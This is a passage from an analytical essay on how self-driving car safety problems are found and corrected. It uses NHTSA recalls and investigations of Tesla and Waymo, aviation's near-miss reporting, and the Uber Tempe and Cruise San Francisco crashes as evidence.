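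Neither approach settles what a car should do when it can't obey every rule at once. For such cases, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used them on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly the car has violated it. Suppose a car can either cross a solid centre line by half a metre or pass too close to a cyclist. If the cyclist rule ranks higher, crossing the line is better, however badly it violates the lower rule. Some rules can be left unranked against each other, so a rulebook doesn't always determine which action is better.

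*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* surveyed this work in October 2025. It cites a method for checking compliance with rules that have exceptions, and a system that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. Automatic translation would save a lot of tedious work, but a person would still need to check the results. A mistake in a formula is worse than a mistake in one drive, because the program would pass every car that made the corresponding error.

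### When the violation is the defect

Regulators have already treated law-breaking as a safety problem before anyone was hurt. The clearest example is the "rolling stop" in software that Tesla released in October 2020 for Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision. The software let cars travel through all-way stop intersections at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping, which is illegal but common among human drivers.

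This was a deliberate feature. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would roll through only if seven conditions were met. For example, the driver had to have the feature switched on, visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars near the intersection. Every road into the intersection also had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

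NHTSA met Tesla about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with an update. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports connected with the feature, but its *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners, calls it a defect related to motor vehicle safety. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, although Tesla decided on it the day after its second meeting with the regulator.

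The recall is good evidence against the injury claim, but it was an unusually easy case. Tesla had designed the behaviour, so nobody had to discover it or look for a cause. Tesla's engineers must have known what a stop sign means, but the feature stayed on the road for fifteen months, so a clear rule is not much use if a company decides not to follow it.

The feature worked only when the car detected nobody nearby, and no one is known to have been hurt, so one can also argue that it was safe. However, a car can fail to detect a pedestrian, and a full stop gives it more time to notice somebody it missed. In any case, the test under US recall law is whether a fault creates an unreasonable risk to safety, not simply whether the car broke a traffic law.

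A much larger recall followed a year later, covering 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, which could go straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or exceed the speed limit (Fortune, 2023). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, NHTSA had raised concerns about the software's behaviour in four kinds of road environment and asked Tesla to file a recall. Again, a driving examiner could have identified many of these faults.

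On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, mostly of cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Of these, 44 involved no crash and 14 were crashes. Across all the incidents, 23 people were injured and nobody died. The investigation supports both sides to some extent, because most of the evidence came from violations without a crash, but people had already been hurt by the time it opened.

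A driver using FSD remains responsible for obeying the law, so NHTSA is particularly interested in whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, defines the alleged defect as either a response to signals, signs or lane markings that "may constitute a traffic violation" or a failure to warn the driver adequately. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

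In March 2026 Electrek reported that the investigation into traffic violations was still open, as was a separate one into how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA had just upgraded the visibility investigation, but not the traffic one, to an engineering analysis, the more advanced stage that can precede a recall.

Tesla's robotaxis have raised a similar question, with no human driver to share the blame. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition claiming that they speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, the evidence includes three videos from social media, and NHTSA counts four incidents, with no mention of crashes or injuries. The agency has until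 about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. If the claims are true, we can tell that the cars are driving wrongly before a child is hit, because they are breaking a posted speed limit.

### Knowing that it is wrong without knowing why

A car that runs a red light has plainly done the wrong thing, but there are several possible reasons. It may have missed the light, read red as green, or followed a light meant for another lane. Or it may have recognized the red light and gone anyway. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer can't tell from the law which one to make.

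NHTSA's December letter shows how much more an investigator needs to know. For each crash, the agency asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It was to cover how the software classified the signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct, whether the software's perception conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the problem was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since done something about that intersection, but a repair for one intersection may leave the same failure in place elsewhere.

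Defenders of this view reply that engineers can do a lot before they know the cause. They can identify the failure mode by searching the fleet's recordings for the same violation and working out when it happens. They can keep the cars away from places where it happens. Once they have a repair, they can use the formula as a regression test, which any new version of the software will fail if it sets off beside a stopped bus. These are advantages over having only a vague report that a car "drove badly".

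But searching the recordings works only if they contain the right information. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If a car never detects the flashing lights, its log shows no lights, *D* is false throughout, and the formula counts as true even if the car drives straight past the bus. The check therefore depends on the same software it is meant to test. According to Waymo, its car in Atlanta could not see the lights or stop sign, so a checker that relied on that car's log might have found no violation.

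Companies can reduce this problem by reprocessing the raw sensor recordings later, with slower and more accurate software than a car can run in traffic. They can also use evidence from outside the car, such as a parent's video or a media report like the one about Atlanta. Still, a company that relies on automatic checks will tend to miss the violations that its cars could not detect, including some of the most dangerous.

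### Duties without numbers

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix what to do in advance, from standards, which require someone to judge what was reasonable. The Texas chapter that contains the school bus law has both. Under its rules, a driver passing a stationary ambulance with its lights on must generally leave the nearest lane or slow to at least 20 miles an hour below the limit, if the limit is 25 or more, and a driver who intends to turn must signal for the last 100 feet. Under its standards, a driver may turn off a direct course only if the movement "can be made safely", must approach a yield sign at a "reasonable" speed, and may pass certain stopped streetcars only with "due caution" for pedestrians.

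The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A court can ask whether a particular manoeuvre met that standard, but no formula gives the answer, and sensible people may disagree.

This matters for themafia's prediction because courts often work out what a standard requires after a crash. A crash is also the easiest way to see that a driver has breached such a standard. Under Texas law, if a driver goes past a yield sign without stopping and then collides with a vehicle in the intersection, the collision is "prima facie evidence" that the driver failed to yield.

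However, it isn't the only way. Another Texas section presumes that certain drivers failed to yield if they were in a collision or interfered with other traffic, so making somebody else brake can be enough. Many breaches of a standard are also obvious. A car that passes within a foot of a toddler at 40 miles an hour is clearly not being driven with "due caution", even if the term has no precise definition. The uncertainty is mostly about borderline cases, which are generally less dangerous.

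A company can also set its own limit, stricter than any plausible reading of the law. If reasonable people disagree about whether 15 or 20 miles an hour is safe beside a crowded pavement, the car can drive at 15. It can't always take the most cautious option, though, because it would obstruct traffic. Sun and colleagues counted it as a violation when Apollo sat still at a green light.

### Rules that collide

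Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus in Texas that is signalling a stop, and an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The law requires the car to drive immediately to the right-hand edge of the road and stop there, but also not to proceed until the bus moves or turns off its signal. Most people would pull over a few metres without passing the bus. Under the formula above, that is a violation because the car moved.

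The formula could forbid passing the bus rather than all movement, which would also let the driver close up the queue. But a car that lurches forward and stops just short of a child would then satisfy the formula. Each version has its own mistakes, and the engineer may not notice them until a case such as an ambulance arriving exposes them.

Waymo says its school bus failures came from a similar conflict, between waiting for a bus and not obstructing one. Its engineers knew both expectations, but knowing them was not enough to predict when the car would follow the wrong one.

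One reply is that computers are good at looking for such conflicts. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning traffic rules into timed automata, which are models that move between states according to clocks, and running several together to see which rules can conflict. The 60 Chinese rules that Sun and colleagues identified make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, which are far too many for a committee to check but not for a computer. Once engineers know about a conflict, they can use a rulebook to rank the rules, and they can do all this without driving a car.

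However, the search can find only conflicts between rules in the model, and only in situations the model can represent. Someone also has to choose the ranking, and the traffic code often gives little help. Human drivers usually get by on common sense, and police officers and courts overlook harmless technical violations. A company that ranks one rule below another is deciding in advance, for every car it owns, when to break the law. That deserves more scrutiny than a driver who edges over a line to let an ambulance pass, but engineers can still make that decision before an accident.

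### Where the law runs out

Some dangerous driving breaks no precise rule. When a car brakes for a phantom obstacle, its brake lights come on, so it has probably complied with the Texas requirement to signal before slowing suddenly. A checker that tested only for that requirement would pass the car, even though the driver behind would object to the braking.

Traffic law also gives little guidance on what to do after a collision. American states generally require a driver who has injured somebody to stop at or near the scene and help. Some also require drivers to move their cars out of traffic after a minor crash. A human driver who has just hit a pedestrian probably does not need to be told which of these duties applies, or to look under the car before moving it.

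In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

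The Cruise crash is the hardest kind of case for the view that the law is enough. Pulling over after a crash is often the right thing to do, but no traffic code specifies how sure a computer must be that nobody is under the car. Cruise made its repair after a woman had been badly hurt.

The missing knowledge was more about how the software could fail than about right and wrong. Everyone at Cruise would have agreed beforehand that a car must not drive off with a person beneath it, but they had not anticipated that the software could misjudge where the car had hit someone and then follow an instruction suited to a different kind of crash. Where the law has no rule, designers can set the expected behaviour themselves, for example by having the car stay still after any collision until it can rule out a trapped pedestrian.

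## The view that harmless incidents can teach a whole fleet

Cruise corrected its software only after one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street. Optimists such as jefftk can accept that some lessons come from injuries, but they think most come from low-speed mistakes that hurt nobody.

### One lesson for every car

A driver who reverses into a low bollard in a car park will probably look harder next time, and may tell a friend, but everybody else who parks there still has to discover the bollard for themselves. The driver may also forget about it, just as people can forget the school bus rules if they haven't come across a school bus for years.

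A driverless car records what its sensors detect, so engineers can replay its approach to the bollard repeatedly. After they fix the fault, the recording can serve as the regression test that krisoft recommended. Even years later, any new version of the software that hits the bollard will fail the test. Future cars will benefit too, whereas every new human driver has to learn from the beginning.

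A federal investigation of Waymo gives a rough idea of how many incidents engineers can learn from without anyone being hurt. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws, including 17 collisions, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The agency had found 367 reports by the time it closed the investigation in July 2025. Of these, 109 involved crashes, and one crash caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

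That is encouraging, but one injury is too few to give a reliable rate. The true chance of injury in such a crash could be as high as about 5%. The investigation also dealt mostly with cars hitting things like gates and parked vehicles, which seldom hurts anyone.

### Why slow mistakes are cheap

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The energy of a moving car is proportional to the square of its speed, so if Waymo's figures are right, the car had lost about seven-eighths of its energy before it hit the child.

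A car that stops out of caution can cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed a set of Waymo crashes and found only one in which a moving Waymo hit a vehicle or pedestrian and could plausibly bear some responsibility. In the other cases where Waymo may have been at fault, its car had stopped in the wrong place or for too long, including once on a freeway just after an entrance ramp. When a car's software can't work out how to proceed, the car can usually stop on a quiet street at little risk, but stopping on a freeway may be the most dangerous thing it can do. jefftk's argument therefore becomes weaker as the cars move on to faster roads. Even at low speed, a car can seriously injure someone who is already under it.

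### Two collisions with one pickup

Waymo's first recall comes close to what krisoft had in mind. It followed the two collisions with a backwards-towed pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane and that the pickup's trailing wheels were turned sharply to one side. The pickup therefore stuck out into the next lane, where the front left corner of a Waymo car coming up behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

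Neither car had a passenger, and the damage was minor. This was probably due as much to luck as to caution, because everyone was travelling in the same direction at similar speeds.

A vehicle usually moves roughly the way it faces, and a trailer usually swings back into line behind whatever is pulling it. This pickup did neither, which could explain why the software mispredicted its path. Waymo has not explained where the software predicted the pickup would go, and it gave no cause in the section of the recall form meant for one.

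The engineers couldn't have learned about this failure from traffic laws, although everyone knows that cars shouldn't hit pickups. They learned about it from cars on the road, as themafia said they would have to, but no one was injured.

Waymo's field safety team examined the collisions, and engineers prepared an update ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the company rigorously tested and validated the fix, but it does not describe the tests. At a minimum, engineers would want to replay both approaches in simulation and vary the angle, speeds and lanes. They would also need to test the software with ordinary trailers, since software that predicted every trailer would veer sideways might brake behind every caravan.

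The first cars received the update nine days after the collisions, and all 444 affected vehicles had it by 12 January. Waymo first discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December and did so four more times before its Safety Board decided on 7 February to file a recall, more than three weeks after every car had the update.

It is harder to tell whether the fix held. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024 and had apparently come across one tow truck like this. At that rate, it would have come across about 19 more in the next 190 million miles. An estimate based on one tow truck could easily be several times too high or too low, but Waymo has probably driven far enough since then to know whether the fix works.

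### The gates and chains kept coming

The barrier collisions took much longer to deal with. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that the agency knew of no injuries but was concerned about collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Some of the incidents under investigation happened near pedestrians.

Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo began installing the corrected software on 7 November 2024 and had updated the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the sixteen collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the recall report does not specify which version that car had. In May 2025, Waymo decided on the recall, which covered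 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation two months later, citing this recall and an earlier one that followed a collision with a utility pole.

The collisions continued. The website Platform Aeronaut republishes crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. One, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed barrier arm in July 2025 and then drove into it at 2 miles an hour. Other reports on the site describe Waymo cars hitting chains in or at the entrances to parking lots in Phoenix, Tempe, Los Angeles and Austin between April and September 2025, at speeds of up to 8 miles an hour. In Daly City, a Waymo car turned left into a movable traffic barrier.

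In two other cases, the car seems to have misjudged the timing. In Los Angeles, a barrier arm opened for a Waymo car and closed again before the car had left. In Scottsdale in June 2026, a car followed an SUV through an open pair of barrier arms and drove into them as they came down.

These eight collisions injured nobody, but they are hard to reconcile with krisoft's "Problem solved". A ninth case, in Tempe, is less clear, because a gate swung out into the road and struck the side of a Waymo car that was pulling away from the kerb.

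Waymo said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, not that it eliminated them, and that may well be true. Before the update, a fleet averaging perhaps 600 cars had sixteen such collisions in about two years. If the fleet averaged 2,500 cars between April 2025 and June 2026, the old rate would have produced about 40 in those fifteen months. The eight in these reports are a minimum, but the fix looks useful unless there were dozens more.

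This comparison is less reliable because the fleet sizes are rough guesses from the number of vehicles in each recall, and because NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, so some later bumps may never have appeared in its data. Comparing collisions per thousand barriers encountered before and after the update would settle the matter, and Waymo could probably work out those rates from its logs.

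Two incidents in Chandler, Arizona, also raise doubt about how quickly a fleet learns from one car's incident. In May 2025 a Waymo car drove east through a gate opening in a parking lot at 9 miles an hour and hit its underside on the sliding gate's raised track. Another did the same in June at 10 miles an hour. The published reports omit the exact addresses, so these may have been different gates. If it was the same gate, Waymo had not prevented a repeat a month later, even though a note on the map might have been enough. Waymo can make such changes, since its remedy for the utility pole collision included a map update as well as new software, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).

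### What aviation does with a near miss

MindSpunk compared this to aviation, where one crash is part of the case for learning from near misses. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

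Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to report near misses and hazards in confidence. They send the reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that they promptly report.

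Airlines also look for trouble that no one has reported. Many routinely run data from ordinary flights through software that flags, for example, an approach that was too fast or too steep, even if the landing was smooth. An FAA programme pools such data from many airlines, so analysts can tell whether a problem is specific to one airline or arises at an airport they all use.

After an aviation accident, investigators look for causes, and international rules make prevention their only purpose. Courts can decide who was to blame in separate proceedings. If the investigators find a hazard, regulators can make everybody deal with it. Aleksandar Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice had blocked its speed sensors and the pilots had held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all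 its A330s and A340s, and pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude.

Flight 447 is a difficult example for optimists, however. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in the same way before 2009 and landed safely, but the industry did not act on those harmless incidents in time.

Aviation's safety gains are impressive. Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety with the FAA and NASA, puts the fatal accident rate at about 100 per 100 million miles in the late 1920s, 10 in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. He says flying is now 1,000 times safer than it was in the 1970s.

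That last figure can't be right on the same measure. Bauranov says the 1920s rate would produce 20 fatal crashes a day at today's traffic, which implies about 20 million miles of flying a day, or 7.3 billion a year. If flying were 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s, there would be one fatal accident per trillion miles, or about one every 137 years. But by his own account, passengers died on US airlines in five of the last 15 years, including in the 2025 collision over Washington. Even if each of those years had only one fatal accident, flying would be only about 20 times safer than in the 1970s.

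On Bauranov's figures, the accident rate had already fallen a thousandfold before ASRS existed. Better engines, navigation and air traffic control must account for much of that, along with lessons from crashes. Bauranov writes that aviation advanced "one catastrophe at a time", which is much closer to themafia's view than to jefftk's. Confidential reporting may have contributed a lot to later improvements, but we can't tell how much from accident rates alone.

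Robotaxis have some advantages that aviation lacked in its early decades. A car records its mistakes automatically, so nobody has to decide to report them, as a pilot does. Investigators took two years to find Flight 447's fuselage on the ocean floor, but Waymo's engineers can start replaying a collision the same day. They can also install a fix in every car within a few weeks, without retraining anybody.

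But the surrounding institutions are much weaker. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting does not require companies to report near misses. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* explains that when the agency opened its 2024 investigation, it knew about the collisions from Waymo's own filings but had to learn from public reports that Waymo cars had driven in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby. A company can learn from such an event in private, but other companies and the regulator may never hear of it.

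The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be hard to copy because it promises leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes. In a robotaxi, software does the pilot's job, so the company that wrote it would be the one reporting a mistake. Sparing the company any penalty might encourage openness, but it would also protect the people best able to prevent the fault. It would make more sense to protect individual engineers and remote assistance workers who report problems, while keeping the company's existing duty to recall defective software.

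### A shared driver shares its defects

The shared software that spreads a lesson to every car also spreads faults to every car. A recall report must estimate the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. In a recall for loose seat bolts, that may be 2%. For Waymo's towed-pickup and barrier recalls, it was 100%. The estimate was also 100% for the 3,791 vehicles in the flooded-road recall, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

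Two human drivers might both have hit that pickup in Phoenix, but we could have learned little from the first driver's mistake about what the second would do. With two Waymo cars, the second collision was almost predictable. Waymo cars have also repeated a mistake in different cities. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1 reports at least 13 such incidents before the recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

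The number of repeats depends on how fast the company works. Suppose a failure happens *r* times per mile, the fleet drives *m* miles a week, and it takes *T* weeks from the first incident to repair all the cars. If they keep driving as before, the company should expect up to

*rmT*

repeats. (The real number will be a little lower, because some cars get the repair before others.) For a failure that happens once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week and a repair as quick as the one for the pickup, which took 32 days, this comes to about two.

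If the fleet grows tenfold, the company will discover the failure ten times sooner, the advantage optimists usually cite. But it should expect about 18 repeats instead of two unless it also repairs the cars ten times faster. The company can also limit repeats by taking cars off the road, which reduces *m*, and better software may reduce *r*.

Human drivers share defects too. Nearly all of them drive worse when they are tired, and many look at their phones. Both cause deaths, and neither can be fixed with an update. A shared software fault can be corrected, so the objection is mainly an argument for repairing faults quickly and limiting where the cars drive in the meantime. It does not show that human drivers, who are more varied but cannot be updated, would be safer.

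### Where the lesson stops

An update to Waymo's software doesn't fix a Tesla or a Zoox. Bauranov thinks this is the industry's main weakness, and the Cruise crash is his chief example. Eight months after that crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier hooked on to it. When the car tried to pull over, it pushed the barrier along and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov writes that NHTSA's incident database still shows such incidents two years after the Cruise crash, and that robotaxis "keep moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians, and pets".

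If he is right, this is a serious failure to learn, but he doesn't say how many incidents there were or how he chose them. Cars that keep moving after a collision include those that roll a few feet while braking and those that drive off with somebody underneath, but only the latter repeat Cruise's mistake. Robotaxis also drive much more now than they did in 2023, so we would need to know whether such incidents have become rarer per mile.

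The barrier incident is better evidence than the general claim because it can be dated to a time when the Cruise crash was already one of the best-known events in the industry. Waymo did not need a confidential reporting system to hear of the crash, but it had no duty to show that its own cars would not do something similar.

Bauranov's proposal includes such a duty. Congress would let NHTSA issue all operators safety directives modelled on the FAA's airworthiness directives. Once one company's cars showed a dangerous failure, every other company would have to test for it, correct it if necessary and prove by a deadline that it had done so. NHTSA would define the unsafe behaviour but let the companies decide how to write the software.

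After the Cruise crash, for example, each company might have had to test its cars with a dummy under the bumper. The companies would not have needed to share code, which matters because their systems differ so much that one company's repair might be useless in another's car.

The rest of Bauranov's proposal covers how incidents are reported and analyzed. He wants a common set of categories for incidents, because regulators can't spot a pattern if each company describes the same failure differently. He would extend mandatory reporting to events such as emergency braking, sensor failures and takeovers by remote operators. He also wants independent, public analysis of the most significant incidents and a confidential way to report near misses.

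Much of this seems sensible, but it could produce a lot of reports. If each car braked hard once every thousand miles (an invented figure), Waymo's fleet alone would generate 4,000 reports a week. According to Bauranov, NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Its staff could not read that many reports, so the agency would need software to sort them, like the software airlines use for flight data.

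Outsiders can't yet make even simpler comparisons. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive but other companies do not, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for them. Bauranov complains that Tesla's crash summaries in the federal database are redacted, but EVWire (2026) has since listed 17 Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin with unredacted descriptions.

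For now, sharing incident information between companies would prevent fewer repeat incidents than Bauranov's essay suggests. He reports that Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, and that its cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in a school year. Waymo already had all the information about those incidents, but its cars still repeated the mistake. Sharing would help newer companies most, because they have the fewest miles of their own to learn from.

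Meeting Bauranov's stated goal of "zero repeats" would depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. A car that drives into a chain may have a quite different fault from one that a barrier arm catches on its way out. A regulator would find that Waymo had failed to learn if it put both incidents in the same category, but might find two new problems if it separated them.

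## Whether dangerous failures can be found before they happen on the road

If engineers can find a dangerous failure in the office, they don't need any incident to learn from. Two crashes that injured people give some idea of how realistic it is to find failures this way, because investigators have published what the software was doing at intervals of a fraction of a second. Both cases are old, and neither company's system is still on the road, but no later crash has a published record as detailed.

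### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving software. Uber relied on an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

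The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. But NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also describes how the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian.

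| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
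| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A person watching Herzberg for a second could have seen that she was crossing the road, but without those positions the software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane.

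Classifying her correctly would not have solved everything either. The software was not designed to account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might want to cross the road. It could predict such a path from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software treated the situation as an emergency but held off braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried about cars braking violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded when it began. When the delay ended, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alarm and planned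 a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

When the one-second delay began, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. If the car had started braking without the delay, and the brakes had taken three-tenths of a second to take hold, it would have hit her at about 19 miles an hour, with a quarter of the energy of the actual impact.

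A design review could have found most of these problems. Uber trained its operators with motorized dummies that acted as jaywalking pedestrians, although its software did not properly account for jaywalking. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk.

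The discarded history is less obvious. Finding it would have required reading how the tracking worked or running a simulation in which an object's classification kept changing. Uber's engineers already knew about the braking delay because they had put it there.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which overstates the system's performance, but Thatcham Research, a British research group, also tested a real Volvo with a dummy pushing a bicycle. That car either missed the dummy or slowed down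 a lot before hitting it.

It is harder to say whether Uber's fatal crash had harmless precursors. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Fortune (2018) quotes his warning that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and reports him saying that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. He also described a car swerving onto a pavement in Pittsburgh, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*.

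That does not fit well with the company records that the NTSB examined, which list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting smaller bumps, or cars that people were driving by hand. He blamed operators as well as the technology, and described a badly run test programme. Nothing in the published excerpts would have pointed an engineer to the discarded tracking history.

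Uber's own recordings probably contained better warning signs. Operators routinely met jaywalkers, and if the software had also kept reclassifying some of them, the recordings would have shown the fault many times without anyone being hurt. This is a guess, because the NTSB's account doesn't cover how the software had classified those people, but Uber could have checked its recordings to find out.

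### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The Cruise crash looks like a much better example of a failure that is hard to foresee. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 22 miles an hour. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software could have tracked a pedestrian through that sequence.

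Whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing the stopping calculations in the same analysis, says the car would have missed her entirely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was going 18.4 miles an hour. Braking at 0.9 g, it would have needed about 12.5 feet to stop, which left a third of a second to react and apply the brakes, barely enough for a computer.

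The dragging is the more important failure for this dispute because the car had already stopped. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) published Exponent's explanation of why the software mistook the impact for a side collision. The software used its latest tracking of nearby objects to work out where on the car the collision had occurred. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

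The software would have triggered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but here it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error made the software treat its position as unacceptable. After about a twentieth of a second at rest, the car set off again and dragged the woman underneath it for 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. The software never identified that somebody was there. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates, which triggered a fault response. Koopman says it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

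A car that knocks somebody down can end up on top of them, whatever happened beforehand. A reviewer could have foreseen that without imagining the Nissan, the tumble over the roof and the raised leg, which would have been unreasonable to expect. Cruise's designers had evidently thought about hitting people, since the software ranked collisions by likely injury and treated any unidentified object as a person unless it seemed to be a vehicle or something large. Their mistake was to let the decision to drive on depend on locating the impact correctly, when the sensors have a poor view of it. They could have asked in an ordinary design meeting what would happen if the location was wrong.

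NHTSA's 2017 guidance had already listed a car's behaviour after a crash among 12 safety elements for developers to consider. Cruise also had remote assistance workers who could have looked at the scene, and they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. Koopman argues that cars should wait briefly for such help after a collision. He suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off at once.

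After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its old driving data and running simulations to find out when the failure could happen again. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have two to 21 such collisions a year.

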